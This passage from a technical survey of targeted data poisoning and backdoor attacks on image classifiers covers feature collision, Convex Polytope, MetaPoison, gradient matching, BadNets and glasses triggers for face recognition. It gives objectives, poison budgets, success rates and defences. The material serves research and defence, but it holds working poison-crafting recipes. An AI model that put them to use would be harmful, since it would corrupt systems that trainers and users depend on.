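Shafahi and colleagues first attacked a network in which only the last layer was trainable. They reused Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task and frozen Inception v3 network. In each run, they chose one test image as the target, added one poison to the training data, and trained the last layer from random weights. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets (698 dogs and 401 fish), with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4.

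The poison works here by rotating the decision boundary. If the target is a fish, the poison is a dog image whose embedding lies among those of the fish. The embeddings are fixed, so the classifier can only fit the label "dog" by moving the boundary past the poison. Its scores for the poison and the target differ by $w \cdot (f(p) - f(t))$, where $w$ is the weight vector that separates the two classes. If the poison is on the dog side and further from the boundary than it is from the target, the target is also on the dog side. Shafahi and colleagues stopped the optimisation when the distance between the two embeddings fell below 3 units, the smallest distance between any two training images, or after 1,000 iterations. In the retrained classifiers, the boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data.

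The classifier could rotate that far with little loss of accuracy because it had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues point out that under these conditions the classifier is certain to fit every training example, as long as there are no duplicates, and they warn that a success rate of 100% is not generally possible. The 1,800 clean images leave at least 248 independent directions in which the weights can change without altering the score of any clean training image. Unless the poison's embedding is an exact linear combination of the clean ones, the classifier can fit the poison by changing its weights in these directions. The target has almost the same embedding as the poison, so it gets the same label.

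Adding a third class does not remove this freedom, because the class adds its own weights as well as its own images. When Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat images, the attack still succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets.

The influence-function attack of Koh and Liang had flipped 57% of its targets with one altered image. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper objected that comparing this result with feature collision's was not "an apples-to-apples comparison", because the two attacks limited the pixel changes differently. Koh and Liang capped the change to each pixel, while feature collision only penalises the total. The paper's supplement reports that a version with a cap of 2 brightness levels out of 255 also succeeded every time. That cap is still looser than Koh and Liang's, because their altered images kept the same 8-bit representation as the originals. They also edited an image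 already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the method itself. A clearer advantage of feature collision is that it needs neither the training data nor retraining after each step, while Koh and Liang relied on both.

Later tests on retrained networks produced much lower success rates. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. Feature collision succeeded in 22% of 100 trials. The new layer had 5,120 weights, 512 for each of ten classes, which was enough to fit the poisons. The low success rate is more likely due to the small images and the way they were altered. Each pixel of a poison could change by at most 8 brightness levels, and a 32 × 32 image has fewer pixels across which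 small changes can add up. The training images were also randomly cropped and flipped, which disturbs a collision computed for one exact picture. In a similar test on TinyImageNet, which has larger images, 250 poisons succeeded in 49% of trials.

Collision attacks can fail often even with many poisons. In *SAGE*, a paper on cleaning poisoned data, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) placed 500 collision poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The trainer reused a pretrained network that the attacker knew. The attack succeeded in 15%, 25% and 35% of 20 trials when pixel changes were capped at 8, 16 and 22 brightness levels, respectively. A later method that surrounds the target with poisons succeeded in at least 95% of trials under the same caps.

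### When all layers are retrained

Shafahi and colleagues then let all the layers change. They used a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early image network, already trained on CIFAR-10 and able to classify 74.5% of its test images correctly. They added the poisons to the same training data and continued training for ten passes with a very small step size. The attacker computed the collisions in the feature space of the pretrained network, from which the retraining began.

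Shafahi and colleagues found that an attack with a single poison failed. They made a poison frog whose embedding overlapped with that of a target airplane, but after retraining, the frog's embedding was back among the other frogs and the airplane's was still among the airplanes. The decision boundary in the last layer had hardly moved. They conclude that the collision depends on imperfections in the early layers, which respond too strongly to the poison's small pixel changes, and that training on the poison with its correct label repairs those imperfections.

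This can happen, for example, when the feature is the sum of 100 pixels. Suppose the target differs from the base image in only ten pixels, each brighter by 2. The poison has almost the same sum as the target, but every one of its pixels is brighter than the base image's by 0.2. If training can change the feature as well as the boundary, it can reduce the weights of the other 90 pixels to zero. The target's feature value is then still 20 above the base image's, but the poison's is only 2 above it, so the target and poison are easy to separate.

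To stop the network from separating them, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before computing the collision:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b$$

They call this overlay a watermark, and its opacity $\gamma$ was usually 30%. In the example, the overlay raises the ten pixels by 0.6 each and leaves a gap of 14, which the optimisation closes by adding a further 0.14 to every pixel. If the network again gives no weight to the other 90 pixels, the poison is now 7.4 above the original base image instead of 2. No choice of pixel weights can remove the overlay's contribution, because a linear feature that puts the target at a distance $d$ from the base image puts the overlaid image at $0.3d$. A deep network has more ways to tell the images apart, so the overlay makes separation harder but not impossible.

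The attack also needs many poisons made from different base images. The network can learn to recognise a single frog however the attacker has altered it, but with 50 different frogs it would have to find features that separate all of them from the target at once. The poisons all share a trace of the target and carry the label "frog". In successful attacks, the target's embedding moved over to the frogs during retraining, while the boundary again shifted by only fractions of a degree. The target image in effect acts as its own trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to it at test time.

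With birds as targets and dogs as the desired class, 50 poisons (0.1% of the 50,000 training images) succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials. Shafahi and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the network output the desired class, so a bird misclassified as a cat was a failure. The success rate rose steadily as they increased the number of poisons from 1 to 70, and fell when they used a fainter overlay. These figures are rough because, with 30 trials, the standard error of a 60% success rate is about 9 percentage points.

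They also tried leaving out each ingredient in turn. Attacks on one airplane failed when they made all 50 poisons from the same frog, skipped the collision step, or omitted the overlay. These results are weak evidence of how much each ingredient matters on average, because they come from a single target and the clean network gave that image only about a 70% probability of being an airplane.

Poisoning attacks are more likely to succeed against unusual targets. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poison frogs for each. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes. An outlier has few training images of its own class nearby, so the network can reclassify it without making many other errors. The samples were small enough that the difference could be partly chance,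 but later work supports the finding. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained clean models repeatedly and ranked test images by how reliably the models recognised them. They then ran feature collision against a frozen network with a poisoning rate of 1%, or 25 images. The attack succeeded in 28.4% of attempts against the least reliably recognised images and 1.2% of attempts against the most reliably recognised, although the clean models classified both groups correctly at the end of training. An average success rate over random targets therefore doesn't show how widely the risk varies between images.

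The two experiments of 2018 suggest that poisoning moves the decision boundary to the target when only the last layer is retrained, but moves the target across the boundary when all layers are retrained. One NeurIPS reviewer found the evidence for this contrast weak because Shafahi and colleagues had also changed the network and the dataset between the experiments, and suggested testing both kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The published paper does not include that test, so its measurements describe each case well but do not isolate the effect of retraining all the layers.

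### Whether a person would notice

The dogs and fish in the frozen-network experiment looked unaltered, but the overlaid CIFAR-10 images were less convincing. Shafahi and colleagues judged a 30% overlay often hard to recognise and a 50% overlay noticeable. They admit that frogs with a trace of an airplane looked worse than dogs with a trace of a bird, but argue that an auditor who doesn't know the target and doesn't see the poisons side by side would probably not flag them. For larger photographs, they suggest hiding the target in the scene, for example as an airplane in the sky behind a frog.

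They did not test this on human labellers. The penalty in the objective does not guarantee that people will miss the changes, because a small total change in pixel values can still be visible if concentrated in one place. When *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reproduced the attack with this penalty, one poisoned image of a cat became unrecognisable. Stricter caps on pixel changes prevent such cases but make the attack less effective. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered features and correct labels. That result covers several methods, but it suggests human inspection is a weak defence when the alterations are small.

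A trainer has a better chance of detecting poison frogs by examining the embeddings. Until retraining moves it, a poison frog's embedding lies among those of airplanes, although its label is "frog". *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses this mismatch to remove training images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space. In tests by Han and colleagues, this defence cut the success rate of feature collision from 15–35% to 0–10%, although it found on average only 34 to 115 of the 500 poisons. Measuring accuracy hardly helps to detect the attack, because a successful poison frog barely reduces it.

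### What the attacker has to know

Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the training data, does not assign labels, and does not alter the test image. The attack on support vector machines required much more access and control. They also give an early, explicit account of poisoning by publication, in which an attacker puts the poisons on the web and waits for a bot to scrape them. University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a web page that accompanied the paper, adds the example of an employee who submits a poisoned photo for her company's face recognition system. Neither scenario was tested, and in the experiments every poison reached the training set exactly as the attacker had computed it.

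Some of the credit belongs to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), a slightly earlier paper with two of the same authors. It had already described StingRay, a targeted attack with correctly labelled poisons and a target that the attacker cannot modify, and applied it to four systems, including a malware detector whose engineers, rather than the attacker, decide what counts as malicious. A NeurIPS reviewer considered the two attacks conceptually very similar, since StingRay also looks for poisons that resemble a harmless example in input space and the target in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues replied that StingRay needed poisons to make up at least 12.5% of every training batch, while their own attack needed less than 0.1% of the training set and no control over the batches. The reviewer saw the batch requirement as a flaw in how Suciu and colleagues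 had tested StingRay, not in the attack itself.

The poison-frogs attacker does need the network's weights, because the collision happens in that network's feature space. Shafahi and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that many trainers reuse the same public networks as feature extractors. The practice has continued, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to image generators' reward models, which score pictures and often rely on a frozen public encoder such as CLIP.

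The attacker also needs the exact target image. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reproduced the attack on a fully retrained AlexNet with 50 poisons and then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of trials that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2018 set-up | 92% |
| Common optimiser, with random crops and flips | 51% |
| Network with a different architecture | under 20% |
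| Mirror image of the target at test time | 7% |

The reproduction did better than the original experiments, but it failed in most trials when the attacker guessed the wrong network or when the target was flipped. The attack is therefore a greater threat to fixed files, such as an image already online, than to people and objects in the physical world, which a camera will rarely capture the same way twice. Knowing the network's feature space matters just as much when the trainer retrains only the last layer. In the test with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, success fell from 22% on the network the attacker knew to 7% on two others, and on TinyImageNet it fell from 49% to 2%. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addressed this problem by computing poisons against several networks at once, and Hidden Trigger attacks later used feature collision to plant backdoors.

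If the trainer starts from random weights, the attacker has to compute collisions on a separately trained network, and they may not carry over to the trainer's network. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested this with 500 poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the attack succeeded in 1.33% of trials.

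## Poisoning networks trained from scratch

Feature collision rarely works on a network the attacker has not seen, and almost never on one trained from random weights. Three attacks published in 2019 and 2020 addressed this problem while still using correct labels and leaving the target image unchanged. Tom Goldstein, a co-author of the poison-frogs paper, co-wrote all three papers and the benchmark that cast doubt on much of this work.

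### Surrounding the target image

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues) assumes an attacker who has never seen the trainer's network but can train substitutes on similar data. The attacker could make each poison collide with the target in all the substitutes at once, but this puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on every poison, and the optimisation often meets them by leaving visible traces of the target. In one case, almost a whole fish appeared in a photograph of a hook. A collision in the substitutes also did not guarantee one in the trainer's network.

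The Convex Polytope attack uses several poisons and requires only that the target's embedding be a weighted average of theirs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A linear classifier's score for the target in any class is then the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. So if the desired class has the highest score at every poison, it also has the highest score at the target.

Suppose the target's embedding is $(0, 0)$ and two poisons are at $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$. Each poison is 5 units from the target, but the target is halfway between them, so any linear classifier that fits both poisons gives the target the same label. A single poison at $(1, 0)$ is much closer, but a boundary at $x_1 = 0.5$ separates it from the target.

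With $f_i$ for the $i$-th of $m$ substitute networks, $t$ for the target image and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for the poisons, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(t) - \sum_{j} c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

over the poisons and the weights $c_j^{(i)}$, with a cap on the change to each pixel. The weights can differ between networks, so the target doesn't need to be at the same place within the polytope each time. The attacker alternates between finding the best weights and taking one gradient step on the images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, makes each substitute behave like many slightly different networks.

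In the main experiment, the trainer froze a network pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new last layer on 500 others. Five of these (1%) were poisoned ships, with each pixel changed by at most 25.5 out of 255 brightness levels. The attacker had 18 substitute networks covering six architectures. Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on those six architectures and two others, using 50 target frogs. Its success rate was near or above 50% for most of the eight, while that of feature collision never exceeded 50%.

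When the trainer fine-tuned all layers, Convex Polytope almost always failed. Surrounding the target with poisons in the feature space of several layers raised success above 60% on architectures that the attacker had used as substitutes, but the poisons rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the substitutes. The trainer still started from pretrained weights, so these results did not show that the attack worked on networks trained from scratch.

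The objective also has a weakness, because it is already zero when the target lies on the edge of the polytope, where a small shift in feature space can move the target outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes a faster variant that aims to put the target at the centre. On some networks, its success rate was about 50% higher than Convex Polytope's.

### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the nested problem from the attack on support vector machines, in which the attacker chooses the poisons that do best after the trainer has trained on them. Muñoz-González and colleagues had differentiated through 60 to 200 training updates for deep networks, with almost no effect on the result. MetaPoison differentiates through only two:

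$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_0, P), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_1, P)$$

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta \nabla_P \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

Here $P$ stands for the poisoned images, $\theta$ for the network's weights, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for step sizes. The training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is computed on both the clean and the poisoned images. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is negative if the network assigns the target image to the desired class and positive otherwise.

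A cruder approximation works better, and Huang and colleagues argue that this is because the first few steps capture most of the gradient, while numerical errors grow with every further step. An exact answer would also fit only one training run, with one set of random starting weights and one order of images. The attacker knows neither, so the poisons need to work on average over many possible runs.

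The attacker therefore trains 24 networks and staggers them, so that one has just started, the next has made one pass through the data, and so on. Each update to the poisons averages the gradients from all 24. Every network then trains for one more pass, and those that reach the last stage restart from new random weights. Poisons computed on a single network were ineffective. Without the restarts, success fell from 60% to 51% over 100 trained networks.

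In one test, optimising the poisons reduced the attacker's loss after two training steps from about 9 to about 4. On average, two steps were not enough to change the target's class, but training takes many thousands of steps, and small changes in the same direction accumulate.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons (1% of 50,000 images), ten target images per pair of classes, and six newly trained networks per target. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels and slightly recolour the whole image. Success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the architectures and class pairs, while feature collision never succeeded. Poisons computed on a ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on other architectures, but poisons computed on a VGG13 did much worse on the ResNet20. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service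 that hides its network and training method. With 250 poisons (0.5%), more than 15% of attacks succeeded.

The poisons' embeddings did not collide with the target's, or even lie among those of the target's class. This could make them harder to catch with the nearest-neighbour defence against poison frogs. Because the attacker optimises the outcome directly, the same method can serve other goals. In one variant, the attacker alters images of birds so that the network no longer recognises a particular bird. This succeeded every time, but it used all 5,000 bird images in the CIFAR-10 training set as poisons. Drawing 500 poisons at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than computing 500 as a set, so an attacker does not need every poison to reach the trainer.

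### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to avoid unrolling altogether. If the attacker could add the target image under the desired class, it would affect training only through its gradient, so correctly labelled images with a similar gradient should have a similar effect. The attack looks for small changes $\Delta_j$ to $k$ images $x_j$ of the desired class that minimise

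$$1 - \mathrm{sim}\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(t, y_{\mathrm{adv}}),\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_j + \Delta_j, y_j)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the desired class and $y_j$ is the correct label of each poison. The objective compares only the directions of the gradients, because their lengths vary too much during training to match. Unlike feature collision, it takes in the weights of every layer.

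If the trainer takes a small step of size $\eta$ against a training gradient $g$, the attacker's loss changes by about $-\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} \cdot g$. For example, suppose a network has two weights, the attacker's gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is $(3, 4)$ and the step size is 0.01. A training gradient of $(4, 3)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the attacker's gradient, and the step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.24. A training gradient of $(-4, 3)$ is at right angles to the attacker's gradient, so the step leaves the attacker's loss almost unchanged.

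Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, ordinary training keeps reducing the attacker's loss. But the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights, those of a single pretrained network, while the trainer's network passes through thousands of others. The proof does not show that the alignment will last, but in measurements on a ResNet-18, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and turned negative on clean data.

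To compute the poisons, the attacker starts from random pixel changes and takes 250 gradient steps, clipping the changes to the cap after each one. The attacker repeats this eight times and keeps the best set. Each step also applies random crops and flips to the poisons, as the trainer will. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a cap of 16 levels, the attack always succeeded if the trainer did not crop or flip the images. If the trainer did, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time without its own crops and flips and 91% of the time with them.

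Geiping and colleagues then replaced gradient matching with other objectives and kept the rest of their procedure the same. On a ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases, the Bullseye Polytope objective in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%. The original MetaPoison method reached 42.5%. But on a shallow six-layer network with a looser cap, the Bullseye Polytope objective reached 79% and feature collision 52.5%, so results on small networks were a poor guide to success on deeper ones.

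Witches' Brew was also the first such attack on networks trained from scratch on full-sized ImageNet. With a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 640 images, and pixel changes capped at 8 levels, it succeeded on eight of ten targets, with one ResNet-18 trained for each. All the poisons come from the desired class, and an average ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, so the attacker altered about half the class despite the low overall poisoning rate. Against Cloud AutoML, with twice as many poisons and a cap of 32 levels, one target image received the desired class as the top answer in one of five runs.

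### A common benchmark

By then, the published success rates were hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues pointed out that researchers had used different networks, optimisers, pixel limits and dataset sizes, often with few trials and a single pair of classes. The Convex Polytope paper, for example, had compared an attack with a hard limit on pixel changes to a version of feature collision that only penalised them. Some experiments also drew the pretraining and retraining images from the same dataset, which is unusual in practice.

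In a reproduction of its original set-up, Convex Polytope succeeded in 88% of trials, close to feature collision's 92%. Its success rate fell to 12% with a common optimiser and random crops and flips (the main text gives 19%), and to 16% on a different architecture from the one used to compute the poisons. But it reached 80% when pixel changes were capped at 8 levels, and 100% when the pretraining data came from a different dataset.

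The test on another architecture was hard to pass because Schwarzschild and colleagues had computed the poisons on a single network, while the original attack used 18. In a separate test with 100 poisons among 2,500 images, computing the poisons on several architectures raised the success rate on other networks from 2.5% to 28% for Convex Polytope and from 5% to 33% for feature collision. Convex Polytope therefore had no advantage over the simpler feature collision attack in this test.

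Dataset size also mattered. At a fixed poisoning rate of 1%, Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78% with the same increase in dataset size.

For the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested every attack under the conditions in which feature collision had done poorly. They capped changes to pixel values at 8 levels and applied random crops and flips during training. On CIFAR-10, they used 25 poisons among 2,500 images for a frozen network and 500 among 50,000 for training from scratch. They chose the classes and images at random and computed all poisons on one network. For training from scratch on TinyImageNet, they used 250 poisons among 100,000 images.

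| Attack | CIFAR-10, known frozen network | CIFAR-10, unknown frozen network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

In the benchmark, Bullseye Polytope was still effective against a frozen network that the attacker knew, and Witches' Brew could still poison training from scratch. Witches' Brew's 26% success rate on CIFAR-10 is an average of 45% on the architecture used to compute the poisons, 25% on a second and 8% on a third. Geiping and colleagues got 30% in their own run of this test, and 41% with poisons computed on six networks covering all three architectures. Most of that gain came from the third architecture, where success rose from 8% to 35%. On TinyImageNet,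 the attacker knew the architecture and there were only 25 trials, too few to rank the two best attacks. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison.

### Later tests

Recent work shows that average success rates, like those in the benchmark, can hide large differences between attacks. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, with each of the nine other classes as the desired class and eight newly trained networks per attack. The poisoning rate was 1%, or 500 images. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded on all eight networks, while 17% succeeded on fewer than 40% of them. The higher average does not refute the benchmark, because every target was an airplane and the attacker knew the architecture and training method. Xu and colleagues accept that success drops severely when the attacker has to rely on substitutes for these.

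They also propose estimating the risk to a particular image without running an attack. They start from a clean network and measure the smallest single gradient step that moves the image into the desired class. A small step suggests that the image is an easy target.

Defences have improved too. Geiping and colleagues had found that removing outliers in feature space was little better than guessing, with one filter discarding 248 poisons and 252 clean images. SAGE, from Han and colleagues, instead compares each training image with a small set that an expert has checked. This set must include some confirmed poisons, so someone has to find a few before SAGE can be used. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons from feature collision, Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching, and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less while discarding under 2% of the data.

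### Less knowledge, more computation

The poison-frogs attacker needed the trainer's exact weights. With these later methods, the attacker could use substitute networks, although success still depended heavily on guessing the architecture or using several networks to cover the possibilities. MetaPoison also requires training images for its unrolled steps, while Witches' Brew needs only one trained network and the images that the attacker will alter.

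Poisoning networks trained from scratch initially required a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues spent about six GPU-hours on 500 CIFAR-10 poisons, and Geiping and colleagues estimated that the same method would take over 500 GPU-days on ImageNet. Gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours on ImageNet, starting from a public pretrained network. These methods don't change any labels, but they require the attacker to choose the target image in advance. In the benchmark's reproduction of Convex Polytope, mirroring the target image cut the success rate from 88% to 40%.

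## Triggers in supervised image classifiers

Poison Frogs and the attacks that followed it each target a single image. Two papers from 2017 had already shown how to plant a backdoor, which works on any image that carries the trigger, including images taken after training.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, plant the trigger with a simple recipe:

1. Copy some of the training images and paste the trigger on each copy.
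2. Label the copies as the desired class, whatever they show.
3. Train the network on the original images and the copies together.
4. At test time, paste the trigger on an image to get the desired class.

In this setting, the attacker trains the model. A customer sends a network design and a training set to a cloud company, which returns the trained weights. The customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on held-out images. A dishonest company can alter the data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand. It can't add a separate trigger detector because the customer has fixed the design, so the same network has to both classify images and detect the trigger.

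Gu and colleagues first tried a backdoor attack on MNIST digits, using a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger, after checking that this corner is always dark in clean images. For each of the 90 pairs of source and target digits, the backdoored network classified at least 99.9% of triggered source digits as the target. Its error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. The attack still worked when triggered copies made up 10% of the training set, or about 6,000 images. In some cases, they had to change the step size or batch size to make training converge, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

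They then attacked a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 US road images to recognize stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. The bomb trigger would have been the easiest to catch, because accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a photograph. In that single photograph, the detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

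The last experiment most resembles the later attacks on pretrained encoders. A user downloads the backdoored US network, freezes its convolutional layers, and trains new final layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The attacker has no influence over this retraining and aims only to cause errors. On clean Swedish signs, the resulting network was slightly more accurate than one built from a US network without the backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%). When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network built without the backdoor.

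Gu and colleagues strengthened the attack by editing the weights. In the US network, they had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger. They multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 before the user downloaded the network, which reduced accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so a careful user might have noticed the drop.

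Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained networks, to judge whether a backdoored network could reach users. It was a wiki, so an attacker could add a network or redirect an existing link. Twenty-two entries had no checksum for verifying the download. One popular network did not match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. They suspected an innocent update, but the mismatch showed that a substituted file could easily go unnoticed.

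### An attacker who only contributes data

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who does not control the training. This attacker knows neither the network nor the training set and can only add a few labelled examples, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attacker wants a face-recognition system to recognise anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as, say, an employee with access to the whole building.

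They trained a face-recognition network from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. To poison the data, they chose one person at random, pasted glasses onto photographs of other people, and labelled those photographs as the chosen person. With 57 poisoned photographs, or about 0.01% of the data, medium-sized glasses made the network identify about 90% of test faces as the chosen person. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, as in a network trained without the poisoned photographs, and other glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

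The attacker controlled a larger share of the relevant data than the poisoning rate implies. The dataset has fewer than 500 frames per person on average, so 57 poisons would make up over a tenth of the examples for a typical person. Each pass through the data also used the same number of examples for every person, so the size of the whole dataset did not dilute that share.

The trigger can be fainter in training than at test time. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the poisons at 20% opacity, which made them hard to notice, and used fully visible glasses at test time. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisons still gave a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, the same number gave 7%, and passing 90% took about ten times as many. They suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face.

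Real glasses were less reliable triggers than glasses pasted into images. Five friends posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses, each from five angles. For each person tested, the poisoned images included the 20 photographs of the other four and some digitally edited faces. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, it still failed from some angles with 200 poisoned images.

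Chen and colleagues also tested an attack without a general trigger. They made five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph and labelled them as someone else. In all ten runs, the network gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies of it. This is a dirty-label version of the targeted attack, and it needed less than a tenth as many poisoned images as the glasses trigger did on the same data.

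### Why the network learns the trigger

Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the labels. The object in a relabelled image does not match its label, so the network can fit the label either by memorising that image or by using the trigger. The trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, so learning to detect it is enough to fit all of their labels.

The size of the training updates shows why the wrong label matters. Classifiers usually minimise the loss $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. A gradient step then raises the score of that label in proportion to $1 - q$. Suppose a feature equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be the weight with which it adds to the score for "bird", the desired class. Each image that has the trigger and the label "bird" changes this weight by

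$$\Delta v = \eta\,(1 - q)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the image shows a ship, a network that recognises ships might give "bird" a probability of 0.01, and $v$ rises by $0.99\eta$. If it shows an actual bird, the probability might be 0.99, and $v$ rises by only $0.01\eta$. Clean images never push $v$ back down, because the feature is 0 for all of them.

A wrong label also trains the network to do what the attacker wants. To classify a triggered ship as a bird, the network has to give the trigger more weight than the ship, both in training and at test time. In the MNIST experiment, Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the network's first layer had come to respond specifically to the trigger.

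### Removing the wrong labels

The wrong labels that make the attack effective also make it easier to detect. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, needed only 75 poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (0.15%) to reproduce the BadNets attack on a network that the attacker did not train. But when they planted 100 such poisons, they could find some of them with a crude check. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and computed its loss on every training image. The 300 or so images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, many of them obviously mislabelled.

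The simplest remedy is to paste the trigger only onto images that already belong to the desired class. This barely works, as the bird example suggests. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

To solve this, they made the object harder for the network to recognise while leaving it recognisable to a person. In the example, this lowers $q$ for the real bird, which strengthens the push on the trigger's weight. They tried two methods. One used a generative network, which can produce images between two others, to move the picture 20% of the way towards an image of another class. The other made the picture an adversarial example by changing its pixels to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. They limited the total change to a length of 300, which is about 5 brightness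 levels per colour value if spread evenly. In both cases, they added the trigger afterwards and kept the original, correct label.

The adversarial changes worked better. With 75 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on more than half of the test images for half of the possible target classes. It did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean images unless the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The network then could no longer recognise that class without the trigger.

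Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the features that remain in the image. The generated images were blurry, so a network could fit them by relying on the trigger when other features were missing. An adversarial example contains features of a wrong class, and the trigger has to outweigh them, much as it outweighs the ship in a relabelled image. A test with random noise fits this account. A little noise on the poisons strengthened the attack, while heavy noise, which wiped out the object, made it fail.

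They also measured how much the network relied on the trigger. In one run with 300 poisoned cars, the loss on the poisons was no higher than on clean images throughout training. The loss on the same pictures with the trigger removed stayed high. The network had learned to classify these cars by the trigger and had learned little from the cars themselves.

The basic attack used a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern in one corner, which is easy to see and can be removed or displaced by random crops and flips. Turner and colleagues therefore put a fainter pattern in all four corners, changing each pixel by only 16 of 255 brightness levels. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images (0.6% of the training set). Showing the pattern at full strength at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% in every case where the faint pattern had achieved more than 20%. With the four-corner pattern,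 random crops and flips helped the attacker, perhaps because they make the objects harder to learn.

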